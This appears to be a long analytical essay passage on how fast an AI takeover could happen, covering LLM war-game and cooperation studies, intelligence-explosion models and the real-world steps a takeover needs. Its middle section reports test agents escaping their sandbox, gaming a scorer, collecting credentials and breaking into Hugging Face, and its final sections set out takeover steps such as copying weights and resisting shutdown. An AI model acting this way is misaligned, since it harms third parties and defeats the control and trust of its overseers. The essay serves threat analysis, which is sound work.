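titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, replied in 2023 that the apple would not show what Yudkowsky needed it to show. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about two trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple about ten billion times as hard. The camera would record two objects falling side by side and not towards each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. To keep that idea, the AI would have to assume an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. It would be simpler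 to suppose that the ground pulls on things, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

More frames would soon stop helping, because the two-thousandth is nearly the same as the one before it. Measuring the gravitational attraction between objects takes a deliberate experiment. Henry Cavendish did it in the 1790s with 160-kilogram balls, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts. titotal also revealed that the apple and the grass in the pictures he had shown readers were computer-generated, by programs that contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

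titotal has the stronger argument about the apple. A defender of the story could answer that the equations of general relativity take up less than a kilobyte, so a few megabytes of pictures might be enough to favour them over other short theories. But the AI would also have to work out that there is a camera, a planet and an apple, and these facts take much more space to describe than the laws do. titotal does accept that no real AI would have so little information.

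A model in 2026 doesn't need to deduce physics, because it was trained on the textbooks. The facts it lacks concern particular people and machines, and Yudkowsky's own rules limit what it could deduce about these. He says that data contain no information about a quantity with which they have no correlation. A randomly generated password has no correlation with a company's public web pages, so no amount of thought about those pages will reveal it. Other private facts vary in how easily they can be inferred. A clever reader might guess from job advertisements which software a company uses, but not who is on duty tonight.

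The story also relies on a speed ratio of about 60 billion to one, or half a billion years in three days. The fastest service on sale writes about 250 times as fast as a person speaks. If it also thought 250 times as fast as a person, it would do about two years of thinking in three days.

### Predicting an opponent

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how well models predict what an adversary will do. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast their opponent's next move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw them described only in words.

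The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, compared with about 260,000 spoken by President Kennedy's advisers in 43 hours of recorded meetings during the Cuban missile crisis. With two players a turn, the models averaged about 1,200 words per decision, which a standard service could write in about half a minute. At that speed, a single copy could produce as many words as Kennedy's advisers in under two hours, or in less than eight minutes at 750 tokens a second. The recorded meetings took up only about a seventh of the thirteen-day crisis, and the rest included a good deal of waiting for photographs, ships and letters from Moscow.

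The forecasts were fairly accurate overall, with average errors of 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. But they went badly wrong when a deadline changed how an opponent behaved. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four matches against the other models. It won six of eight games with a deadline, and its median peak escalation per game rose from 175 points to 900.

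In one of these games, Claude was close to victory with one turn left. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Before losing another game, Gemini noted that its opponent's repeated false alarms might be cover for a real strike, but it gave this possibility too little weight and forecast only a threat.

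The list of actions included eight concessions, from a minimal one to surrender, and no model ever chose one. Nuclear moves led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time. In a game against a copy of itself, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then escalated sharply on the same turn. An AI that quickly concluded that a show of force would make people back down could be making the same kind of mistake.

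These games are limited evidence. The deadlines were part of the scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story around it. The developers have since released stronger models. Payne also didn't vary how long the models thought, so the games don't show whether another hour of thinking would have improved their forecasts. And the models played leaders who already had an enemy, so the games provide no evidence that a model would come to see people as an enemy.

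### From a conclusion to a goal

A model can come up with a plan without wanting it to succeed, just as a chess commentator can see that White should sacrifice a queen without wanting White to win. For example, it can work out a villain's best plan for a novelist, or list for a security team the ways an AI might escape. To act against people, it would also need an aim that the plan serves and would have to pursue that aim despite its instructions, and neither follows from knowing that the plan would work.

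Longer thought could still make a model more selfish. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) investigated this with economic games. In one, four players start with 100 points each and either keep them or put them into a common pot. The pot doubles and everyone gets an equal share. A player who contributes gets back only 50 of their own 100 points, so each does better by keeping them, whatever the others do. But if everyone contributes, each ends up with 200.

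| Model family | Contributed without reasoning (out of 100 trials) | Contributed with reasoning (out of 100 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on) | 99 | 93 |

GPT-4o took 1.85 seconds to respond on average, and o1 took 25.89 seconds. If deliberation caused the change from generous to mostly selfish play, about 24 more seconds of it were enough.

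GPT-4o and o1 also differ in their training, which could explain part of the gap. Li and Shirado's first experiment avoided this problem because it used only GPT-4o. When they made it write out 15 steps of reasoning, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%. This is better evidence that the reasoning mattered. But GPT-4o had generated the steps itself, and in an example with five steps, the last step included securing its own interest. A chain with that step is likely to end with GPT-4o keeping the points.

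The selfish choice also turned out badly for the models that made it. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 players. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners but made them less likely to contribute. It chose what earned the most points in a single round rather than what would have earned the most over ten. The researchers had told it only that future interactions were uncertain, not that it would play again.

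Keeping one's points is very different from attacking someone. When o1 saw one player take points from another, it paid to punish the offender in 59 of 100 trials, compared with 98 for GPT-4o. Li and Shirado describe this as a withdrawal from helping others and enforcing norms, not as aggression. Claude's results hardly changed when it reasoned, which suggests that the effect depends on how developers train a model and doesn't inevitably follow from longer reasoning.

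### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was measuring how well the model could exploit flaws in software, so it had turned off many of the usual safeguards. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

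The agents were trying to get a good score. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first account, on 21 July, that they had been "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test. A later inquiry by Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, showed that this was only part of the explanation. The inquiry is summarised in Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat that worked across the whole test. But they had read a public paper about ExploitGym and believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by obvious cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to make their cheating pass as genuine work.

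About 1,200 agents exchanged messages during that week, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. OpenAI explains that its own scorer differed from the public version and did not check how an agent had found its answer. The agents gained nothing from the break-in. They had relied on the published information about the test, which did not reveal how OpenAI's scorer worked.

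The main dates, from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, are as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and around this time an internal team sees some of the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
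| 5 July | Staff investigate an outage, find that agents have compromised an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | The security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents are online and exchanging messages again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |

The agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's machines about three days after getting back online. They then went from a single machine to administrative control over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began. Hugging Face detected the intrusion sooner, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that it had done so earlier that week, largely with the help of its own AI tools.

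These times are much longer than the minutes in the time budget, even though the agents were skilled at this kind of work and didn't have to wait for anyone's approval. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. That is one every 12 seconds, but if 700 agents shared the work, each took only about 25 actions. The attack depended more on the number of agents and their persistence than on how fast each one could think. It succeeded even though people had time to react. Staff had seen signs of trouble since May but had not realised what they meant.

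The agents also reached the general conclusion about resources without prompting. According to OpenAI, some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. Others recognised that Hugging Face was probably off limits. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

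In its technical report, OpenAI adds that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join in. Longer reasoning may have led them towards riskier plans, but they also had more time to come across the messages. OpenAI then repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that attempts to compromise infrastructure could become more than a hundred times rarer. Such a change affects whether a model goes ahead with an attack and has little to do with how quickly it can think of one.

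As far as investigators could tell, the agents did not adopt the goal of acting against people. Greenblatt reports that they tried hard to fool the automatic scorer but only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. In his November lectures, published by 80,000 Hours, Christiano argued that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. According to the introduction to the lectures, the main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and did not aim to take full control. Christiano thinks a similar incident with a much more capable model could be hard to recover from, even if it also began with only the pursuit of a test score. thezvi agrees that an incident could escalate this way but suspects that many people do not believe it.

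## How quickly AI capability could grow

OpenAI's staff took about eight weeks after the first signs of trouble to connect their agents with the break-in at Hugging Face. AI kept improving during that time, partly through research done by AI systems. A company uses its best model to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. This work produces a stronger model, which does a larger share of the research for the next one. If models did all of the research, this loop would be what researchers call recursive self-improvement.

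The pace of this loop matters for takeover because people learn to control AI systems largely from the failures of weaker ones. After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its safeguards, according to its *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Staff needed eight weeks to understand the problem. If progress had been five times as fast, AI systems would have improved in those eight weeks as much as they would in about nine months at the old rate. Staff might then have learned the lessons too late to apply them to the models where they were needed. Slower progress also gives governments and other companies more time to notice a warning and act on it.

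### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's equation for the pace of a takeoff is

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the effort that each further unit of improvement takes. Suppose a system starts with intelligence I = 1 and does all the work of improving itself, so the effort is proportional to I.

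If difficulty is constant and a year's work at the starting level adds one unit, the equation becomes dI/dt = I. Intelligence then doubles every 8.3 months, growing from 1 to 20 in three years. A human team whose effort never grew would raise it only to 4 in that time.

If the difficulty instead rises with the square of intelligence, the equation becomes dI/dt = I/I² = 1/I, and the solution is I = √(1 + 2t), with t in years. The first doubling takes 18 months, the second six years and the third 24 years. The system still does all of its own research and gets better at it, but the problems get harder faster than it improves, so the feedback loop doesn't produce an explosion.

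The equation is hard to apply because there is no agreed unit of intelligence. The difficulty of making a system more intelligent can be constant on one scale and rising on another.

### The returns parameter

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought avoided part of this problem in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They measured software, meaning how much AI capability a company gets from a fixed stock of chips. Their returns parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

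Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Each doubling of software then doubles the research workforce, since the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or better ones that get as much done. But each doubling also takes 2^(1/r) times as much research effort as the one before, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If r is above 1, the doublings speed up. If r is exactly 1, they come at regular intervals, and if r is below 1, they slow down, even though AI is doing all the research.

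Small differences in r greatly change the pace of improvement. The table gives the time for ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, if the first doubling takes three months.

| r | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 256 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 6.2 years |
| 1 | the same time | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 19 months |
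| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 10 months |

In these terms, the constant-difficulty case above has an r of 1 and the other case an r of one third.

Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both stagnation and an explosion within months. They assumed that r falls as software approaches its limits. They thought it about 60% likely that fully automating AI research would produce more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about 20% likely that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time.

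### The case for a very fast rise

The mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Good's first premise, that an ultraintelligent machine would be a better designer than any person, is true by definition. But to speed up progress much, the machine has to outperform the whole research community that built it, with all its specialists and equipment. Running many copies makes this easier, since a company with a million chips could run far more copies of a model than there are AI researchers.

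His argument also depends on each improvement making the next one come sooner, which in Davidson and Houlden's terms means an r above 1. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky offered evidence for this from evolution. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and evolution had little time to redesign them, yet humans built a technological civilisation. He inferred that natural selection had not met steeply diminishing returns. Christiano replied in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that evolution was never selecting for the ability to build technology, so it could leave large gains untouched until late. He expected AI developers, who are always looking for useful abilities, to pick up such gains as they go.

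Bostrom added that a system might reach human level with easy improvements still to come, such as spreading to spare hardware or reading the whole internet. Reading the internet is no longer a plausible late improvement, because language models learn from much of the public web long before they match people at research. Spare hardware is also less plausible now that companies buy nearly all the chips they can get. Bostrom's idea of a "crossover" is more relevant today. This is the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does, after which its growing ability directly speeds up further improvement.

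Yudkowsky compared such a threshold to a nuclear pile, in which adding a little more uranium can turn a reaction that dies out into one that grows by itself. The comparison helps explain why r = 1 matters and how a smooth change in the inputs can have an abrupt result. But it is a poor guide to the speed, because a generation of neutrons lasts a small fraction of a second, while a new generation of models takes weeks or months to train.

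### The case for a continuous rise

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued that progress usually comes from many small improvements made by many people in different places. A single team would then be unlikely to get far ahead of everyone else, because it would depend on other people's work and they would copy its advances. AI development has only partly matched Hanson's description of progress. Several companies have stayed close to one another in capability, as Hanson would expect, and all depend on the same few chip manufacturers. But a handful of companies do most of the frontier research, and they keep some of their best models to themselves.

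Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, somebody will build one that is somewhat worse. That AI will already speed up research, so the strongest system will appear in a world that has been accelerating for some time. This argument doesn't depend on how many companies there are. He also argued that competition closes large gaps, because many people would be searching for any modest change that could make a system vastly more useful.

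An opponent can answer that some abilities are of little use until they are nearly complete. An AI that does 90% of a research project may wait hours for a person to do the rest, so automating the last 10% makes a large difference. A single missing method could also hold back several abilities at once. Both replies are hard to rule out, but the opponent still has to explain why so many improvements over the past few years have been useful on their own.

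Progress so far looks more like Christiano's route than Good's. Models helped with research for years before they could do much of it alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports, for example, that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. But a continuous rise can still be very fast. Christiano's premise is about which systems come first, and it is compatible with any value of r.

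### Experiments take as long as the hardware needs

Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence could solve the world's problems by thought alone. He objects that science can't be done in hours, because even an excellent theory needs experiments, and those can go no faster than the cells, patients or machines involved. A biologist, for example, can't learn what a drug does over five years by thinking about it for an afternoon.

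AI research is less exposed to this objection than biology, since its laboratory is a data centre and nobody has to wait for anything to grow. It still has to wait for computers. Suppose that designing, debugging and analysing an experiment takes six hours, and a model 14 times as fast cuts this to 26 minutes. The gain for the whole cycle depends on how long the experiment runs:

| Experiment | Cycle before | Cycle after | Speed-up |
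|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7 hours | 1.4 hours | 4.9 times |
| 10 hours | 16 hours | 10.4 hours | 1.5 times |
| 60 days | 60.25 days | 60.02 days | none to speak of |

OpenAI describes a gain of the first kind. Its researchers commonly start experiments in the evening and look at the results in the morning. In *Previewing Ultrafast*, OpenAI expects the faster service to allow "multiple iterations during the workday" instead. This is an expectation, not a measurement, and it can apply only to experiments that finish within an hour or two. Researchers' need for sleep probably also accounts for some of the overnight wait. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* reports that OpenAI also uses the service to diagnose faults, where it shortens the time between seeing a problem and testing an explanation.

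Companies can respond by choosing work that suits fast thinkers. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, an interview from August 2026, Greenblatt argues that they already train smaller models than they could afford in order to fit in more rounds. He points out that GPT-4 cost about $30 per million output tokens and Anthropic's Mythos costs only about $50, so models can't have grown as much as the spending on chips would suggest. (Price is an indirect measure of size, and he mentions other causes.)

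Some decisions still need a large experiment. Greenblatt thinks the most likely bottleneck is judgement about large runs, because a company gets only a few tries and an AI has little to learn from. Better thinking could at least reduce the number of wasted runs. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, had heard that many large runs failed because of subtle bugs. Greenblatt expects AI to become good at finding these bugs, since a developer can plant one in a training program, ask a model to find it and check the answer automatically.

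### What METR found inside Anthropic

The most important recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes their main conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

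*Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, reports that one measure of AI progress had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The paper reports confidence that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. It also reports a best guess that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

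Rodriguez reports an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks the test scores support a smaller figure. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs tend to produce a one-time jump in ability. If the analysis allows for a jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, replied that the scores were only the part of the evidence that Anthropic allowed METR to publish.

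That answer is fair, but it gives outsiders little evidence to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one critic of intelligence explosion scenarios said the report was "missing too much". Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the report's conclusions, but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic went further in a later filing, which Rodriguez describes, saying it had crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is two years of progress in one year.

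Progress has also sped up before without AI systems contributing much to the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. Faster progress is therefore weaker evidence of a feedback loop. The new finding is also more striking, because METR's comparison period falls almost entirely after that acceleration, so the doubling came on top of a pace that had already nearly doubled across the industry.

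So the speed-up is probably real, and AI is a plausible main cause, but the 80% figure depends on METR's judgement of evidence that few others have seen.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers, as Cotra (2026) works out step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment.

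Capability depends on training compute and on better methods, which get more capability from each unit of compute. If compute grows no faster than before, all the extra progress must come from better methods. Cotra estimates that methods must then improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, which follows if they had supplied half to two thirds of progress until then. She widens this range to 2 to 3 times because AI may not have caused the whole speed-up.

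Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

research output ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, doubling the output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. One estimate is that this takes about ten times the labour, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about 12, though people often misjudge their own productivity.

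She compares the factor of ten to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. A team ten times as large would achieve less, because it could do more work in parallel but each researcher would work no faster.

Cotra's figure is well above what code output alone would establish. METR's *Notes* summarise an argument by Thomas Kwa that an eightfold rise in the code each contributor merges per day implies that coding agents more than doubled what individual researchers at Anthropic get done. Cotra's estimate depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. If labour mattered more, a smaller increase would explain the same progress.

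### Whether the loop will keep accelerating

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour makes research more effective, and more effective research produces better models. Weakness in any one link could keep the loop from accelerating.

Davidson concludes that the first link is much stronger than he had thought, because two years' worth of progress on the ECI seems to have added a great deal of labour. The third link looks a little stronger to him, and his view of the second hardly changed. The speed-up counts against the most extreme view, on which extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. But it is compatible with a limit at several times today's pace, where researchers have more good ideas than chips to test them on. Some methods may also work only at a scale that nobody has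 reached, in which case better ideas could not replace the larger run. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but was not confident of this. Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion has become more likely, but that "it could still go either way".

OpenAI's research still depends heavily on people, according to its own figures. OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation by mid-August, but high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. By October, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November. They succeeded at monitoring training runs 79% of the time but at launching them only 35%. If people have to do the tasks that agents fail at, those tasks will take up a growing share of the time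 as agents speed up the rest, as in Amdahl's law.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses such data against the forecasts. He argues that the tasks AI can handle inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap widened between June and October. METR found its doubling on well-specified tasks, so both findings can be true. Both matter for takeoff, because a company can use skills like those benchmarks test to improve its models, but the improvement will slow if people still have to do the messy parts of research.

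### Five years of progress in one

Greenblatt estimated the pace of progress at a later stage, after AI roughly matches the best human experts at AI research. In the August interview, his median estimate was four or five years of progress in one year. He compared five years of progress to the jump from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to Mythos 5.

Much of that jump came from compute. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, and Greenblatt thinks Mythos took a little over a thousand times as many. He thinks a company using today's methods and GPT-3's compute could train a model moderately better than GPT-4, about as good as the best model of three years ago. To match five years of overall progress without more compute, developers would therefore need about eight years' worth of better methods.

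To repeat the jump on a fixed stock of chips, software would have to make up for the thousandfold increase in compute and also supply the improvement in methods that came with it, which would take more than ten doublings. Going by the table of returns, if the first doubling takes three months, the first ten take ten months even with an r of 2, and 19 months with an r of 1.2. Greenblatt's median therefore requires strong returns, a much faster first doubling or a growing supply of chips.

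Patel raised a different objection, that much recent progress came from human experts who wrote examples and practice tasks for the models. Greenblatt replied that companies spend perhaps ten or twenty times as much on compute as on such data, and that better ideas about which tasks to build have mattered more than the number of experts. Patel answered that oil is about 1.5% of the economy, but the economy would stop without it. An input can be essential even if it accounts for a small share of spending, so the question remains open.

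In August, Greenblatt expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031. According to thezvi, he had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. After METR's report he said he had been seriously wrong, and Rodriguez reports that he now thinks superintelligence within one or two years is much more likely than he did before. This changes his expected date more directly than his estimate of what would happen afterwards.

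Patel also doubted that skill at research with checkable results would carry over to persuading a president or running a chip factory. Greenblatt expects AI to learn unfamiliar work quickly once it has practised on enough different tasks. His example was a model working on a large codebase it has never seen. He said the model can understand the code in an hour about as well as a person does after a few weeks, but its understanding then levels off well below that of someone who has worked on it for two years.

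## From a plan to control: the steps that wait on the world

A more capable AI would make better plans, but it would still have to carry them out in a world where people own the computers, money and weapons. To take control, it would need computing power for its copies, money, access to people's systems, human helpers, physical force or production, and a way to keep running when people tried to switch it off. It could get some of these over a network in minutes, but others would take years to build.

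### Thinking time and waiting time

Suppose a plan takes T days of thinking at human speed and W days of waiting for outside events. For an AI that thinks k times as fast as a person,

total time = T / k + W

A 90-day plan might consist of 30 days of thinking and 60 days of waiting. An AI that thinks 10 times as fast as a person would finish it in 63 days, and one that thinks 100 times as fast would finish in 60 days and 7 hours. Thinking 1,000 times as fast as a person would save only another six and a half hours. This is Amdahl's law again, with waiting as the part that faster thinking can't shorten.

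The formula treats the waiting as one block, but an AI can wait for several things at once. If the 60 days are three 20-day deliveries that don't depend on each other, it can order all three on the first day and wait only 20 days. The total wait can't be shorter than the longest chain of waits in which each has to end before the next begins. A good planner looks for ways to shorten that chain, so W depends partly on how well the AI thinks, but not on how fast.

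Better thinking also means fewer failures. If a step takes w days and succeeds with probability p, and the AI can retry after each failure, the step will take w/p days on average. Suppose the 60 days are six ten-day steps in a row. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the six steps take 120 days on average, and if the chance is 90%, they take about 67. Better judgement saves about 53 days here, whereas faster thinking could save at most the 30 days spent on thinking. In practice, a failure might also alert somebody, and then the AI may not get a second attempt.

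### What each step waits for

Copying a model is quick. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Sending it takes 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, or 22 hours at 100 megabits a second. The copy then needs suitable chips to run on. If it can use chips that are already running somewhere, it could start the same day, but adding to the world's supply is much slower. In 2024, xAI took 122 days to turn an old factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 chips, which the industry considered remarkably fast.

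How quickly money arrives depends on banks and customers. A card payment gets approval in seconds, a US share trade settles one working day later, and a business may take a month to pay an invoice. A thief doesn't have to wait for customers. The largest single theft on record brought in $1.46 billion of cryptocurrency, according to the security company CrowdStrike (2026). A copy of GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast costs $324 an hour to run, so that sum would pay for about 500 copies running continuously for a year, if the thief could spend it all before anyone froze it.

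Access to computer systems is the step with the best data on speed. CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time from an intruder's first entry into a network to the first move onto another machine. In criminal intrusions it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, which CrowdStrike describes as 65% faster than in 2024. The shortest was 27 seconds. In one case, the intruder began sending data out of the victim's network within four minutes of entering it.

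*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports an even sharper fall, based on investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant. Some criminal groups specialise in getting into networks and then hand over to a second group. The median time between the first entry and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often prepares everything for the second in advance, so nobody had to think faster. CrowdStrike credits AI with speeding up attacks in general, but Kutscher is more sceptical and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to ordinary human and organisational failures.

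These figures cover single organisations, mostly companies. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face took almost 13 hours to go from one machine to controlling several groups of machines. A takeover would require access to many organisations, and some of their most important systems aren't connected to the internet.

An AI that needs human helpers has to work at their pace. People sleep, leave messages unread and consult colleagues before they do anything unusual. Someone who does small jobs online might start within minutes, but winning over a general could take years, if it worked at all. There are no good figures for how long an AI would need to recruit people for something they would normally refuse. Deception may last longer than one would expect. Kutscher reports that North Korean IT workers who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities went undetected for a median of 122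 days.

Many modern weapons and vehicles run on software, so an AI might gain control of some of them as fast as it could break into a network. It would still need people to fuel, load and repair them. Building its own weapons and vehicles would take much longer. Tesla delivered the first cars from its Shanghai factory in December 2019, nearly a year after breaking ground. The chip manufacturer TSMC began building a plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024.

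An AI resisting shutdown would have to keep resisting for as long as anyone was trying to shut it down. According to Kutscher, intruders of all kinds in computer systems went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in 2025, and spies for 122. One kind of malicious software stayed in place for nearly 400 days, much longer than the 90 days for which many organisations keep their records. But it helped these intruders that few people were looking for them. Far more people would search for copies of an AI that had openly attacked a government.

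The AI would also depend on electricity, spare parts and repairs. As long as humans run the power stations and chip factories, they have some chance of reversing a takeover, which would then not meet the definition. An AI could try to coerce or deceive these people into continuing to work, which might take days, or replace them with robots, which would take years. Much of the disagreement about how long a takeover would take is therefore over whether coerced or deceived humans would be enough.

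### Harm at machine speed

Computers have already done great damage faster than people could intervene. According to the official summary reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), US share prices were already down more than 4% on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. A large investor had used a program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to share prices, worth over $4 billion. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) describes how traders then spread the disruption from one market to others within minutes.

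An automatic safeguard helped to end the fall. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that E-Mini contracts had lost 5% in four and a half minutes when the exchange's software paused trading in them for five seconds at 2:45:28. Prices then stabilised. According to IFM (2011), the pause came exactly at the day's low. *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010) recounts that the regulators needed 12 days for a preliminary report and almost five months for their joint findings.

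Two years later, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in one morning. Its software was supposed to fill 212 customer orders, but it sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The loss works out at about $10 million a minute. The regulator's account, SEC (2013), traces the defect to a change Knight made to its code in 2005. The defect did no harm until staff installed an update incorrectly in late July 2012. Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, and nobody acted on them.

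Both events were fast because people had already done the slow work of connecting the programs to the markets, giving them permission to trade and putting large sums of money behind them. An AI in a similar position could do comparable damage in minutes, but keeping control is harder. After the flash crash, prices recovered and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, and Knight could turn its software off. Neither program did anything to prevent this. The two cases are therefore good evidence that one stage of a takeover could last minutes, but weak evidence of how long the whole takeover would take.

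### The bottleneck argument

Kevin Kelly's objection to "thinkism" applies to takeovers as well as to science. *Thinkism*, published in The Technium, quotes a scenario in which an AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out how proteins fold a few hours later. It then orders proteins by email and two days later has a device that can build advanced nanotechnology. Kelly thinks this confuses intelligence with work, and he expects that little would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared. He argues that even physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

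The history of protein folding since then partly supports him. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold became able to predict the shapes of most proteins accurately, but thought alone would not have been enough. It had learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over five decades. Once those data existed, software could predict in minutes or hours what might have taken a laboratory months to measure. How long an AI would have to wait for experiments in a field therefore depends on how much people have already measured.

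Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more moderate version of the argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejects both the idea that these copies would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that they would make little difference. He compares intelligence to an air force's pilots, since adding more pilots doesn't help once there are no planes left for them to fly.

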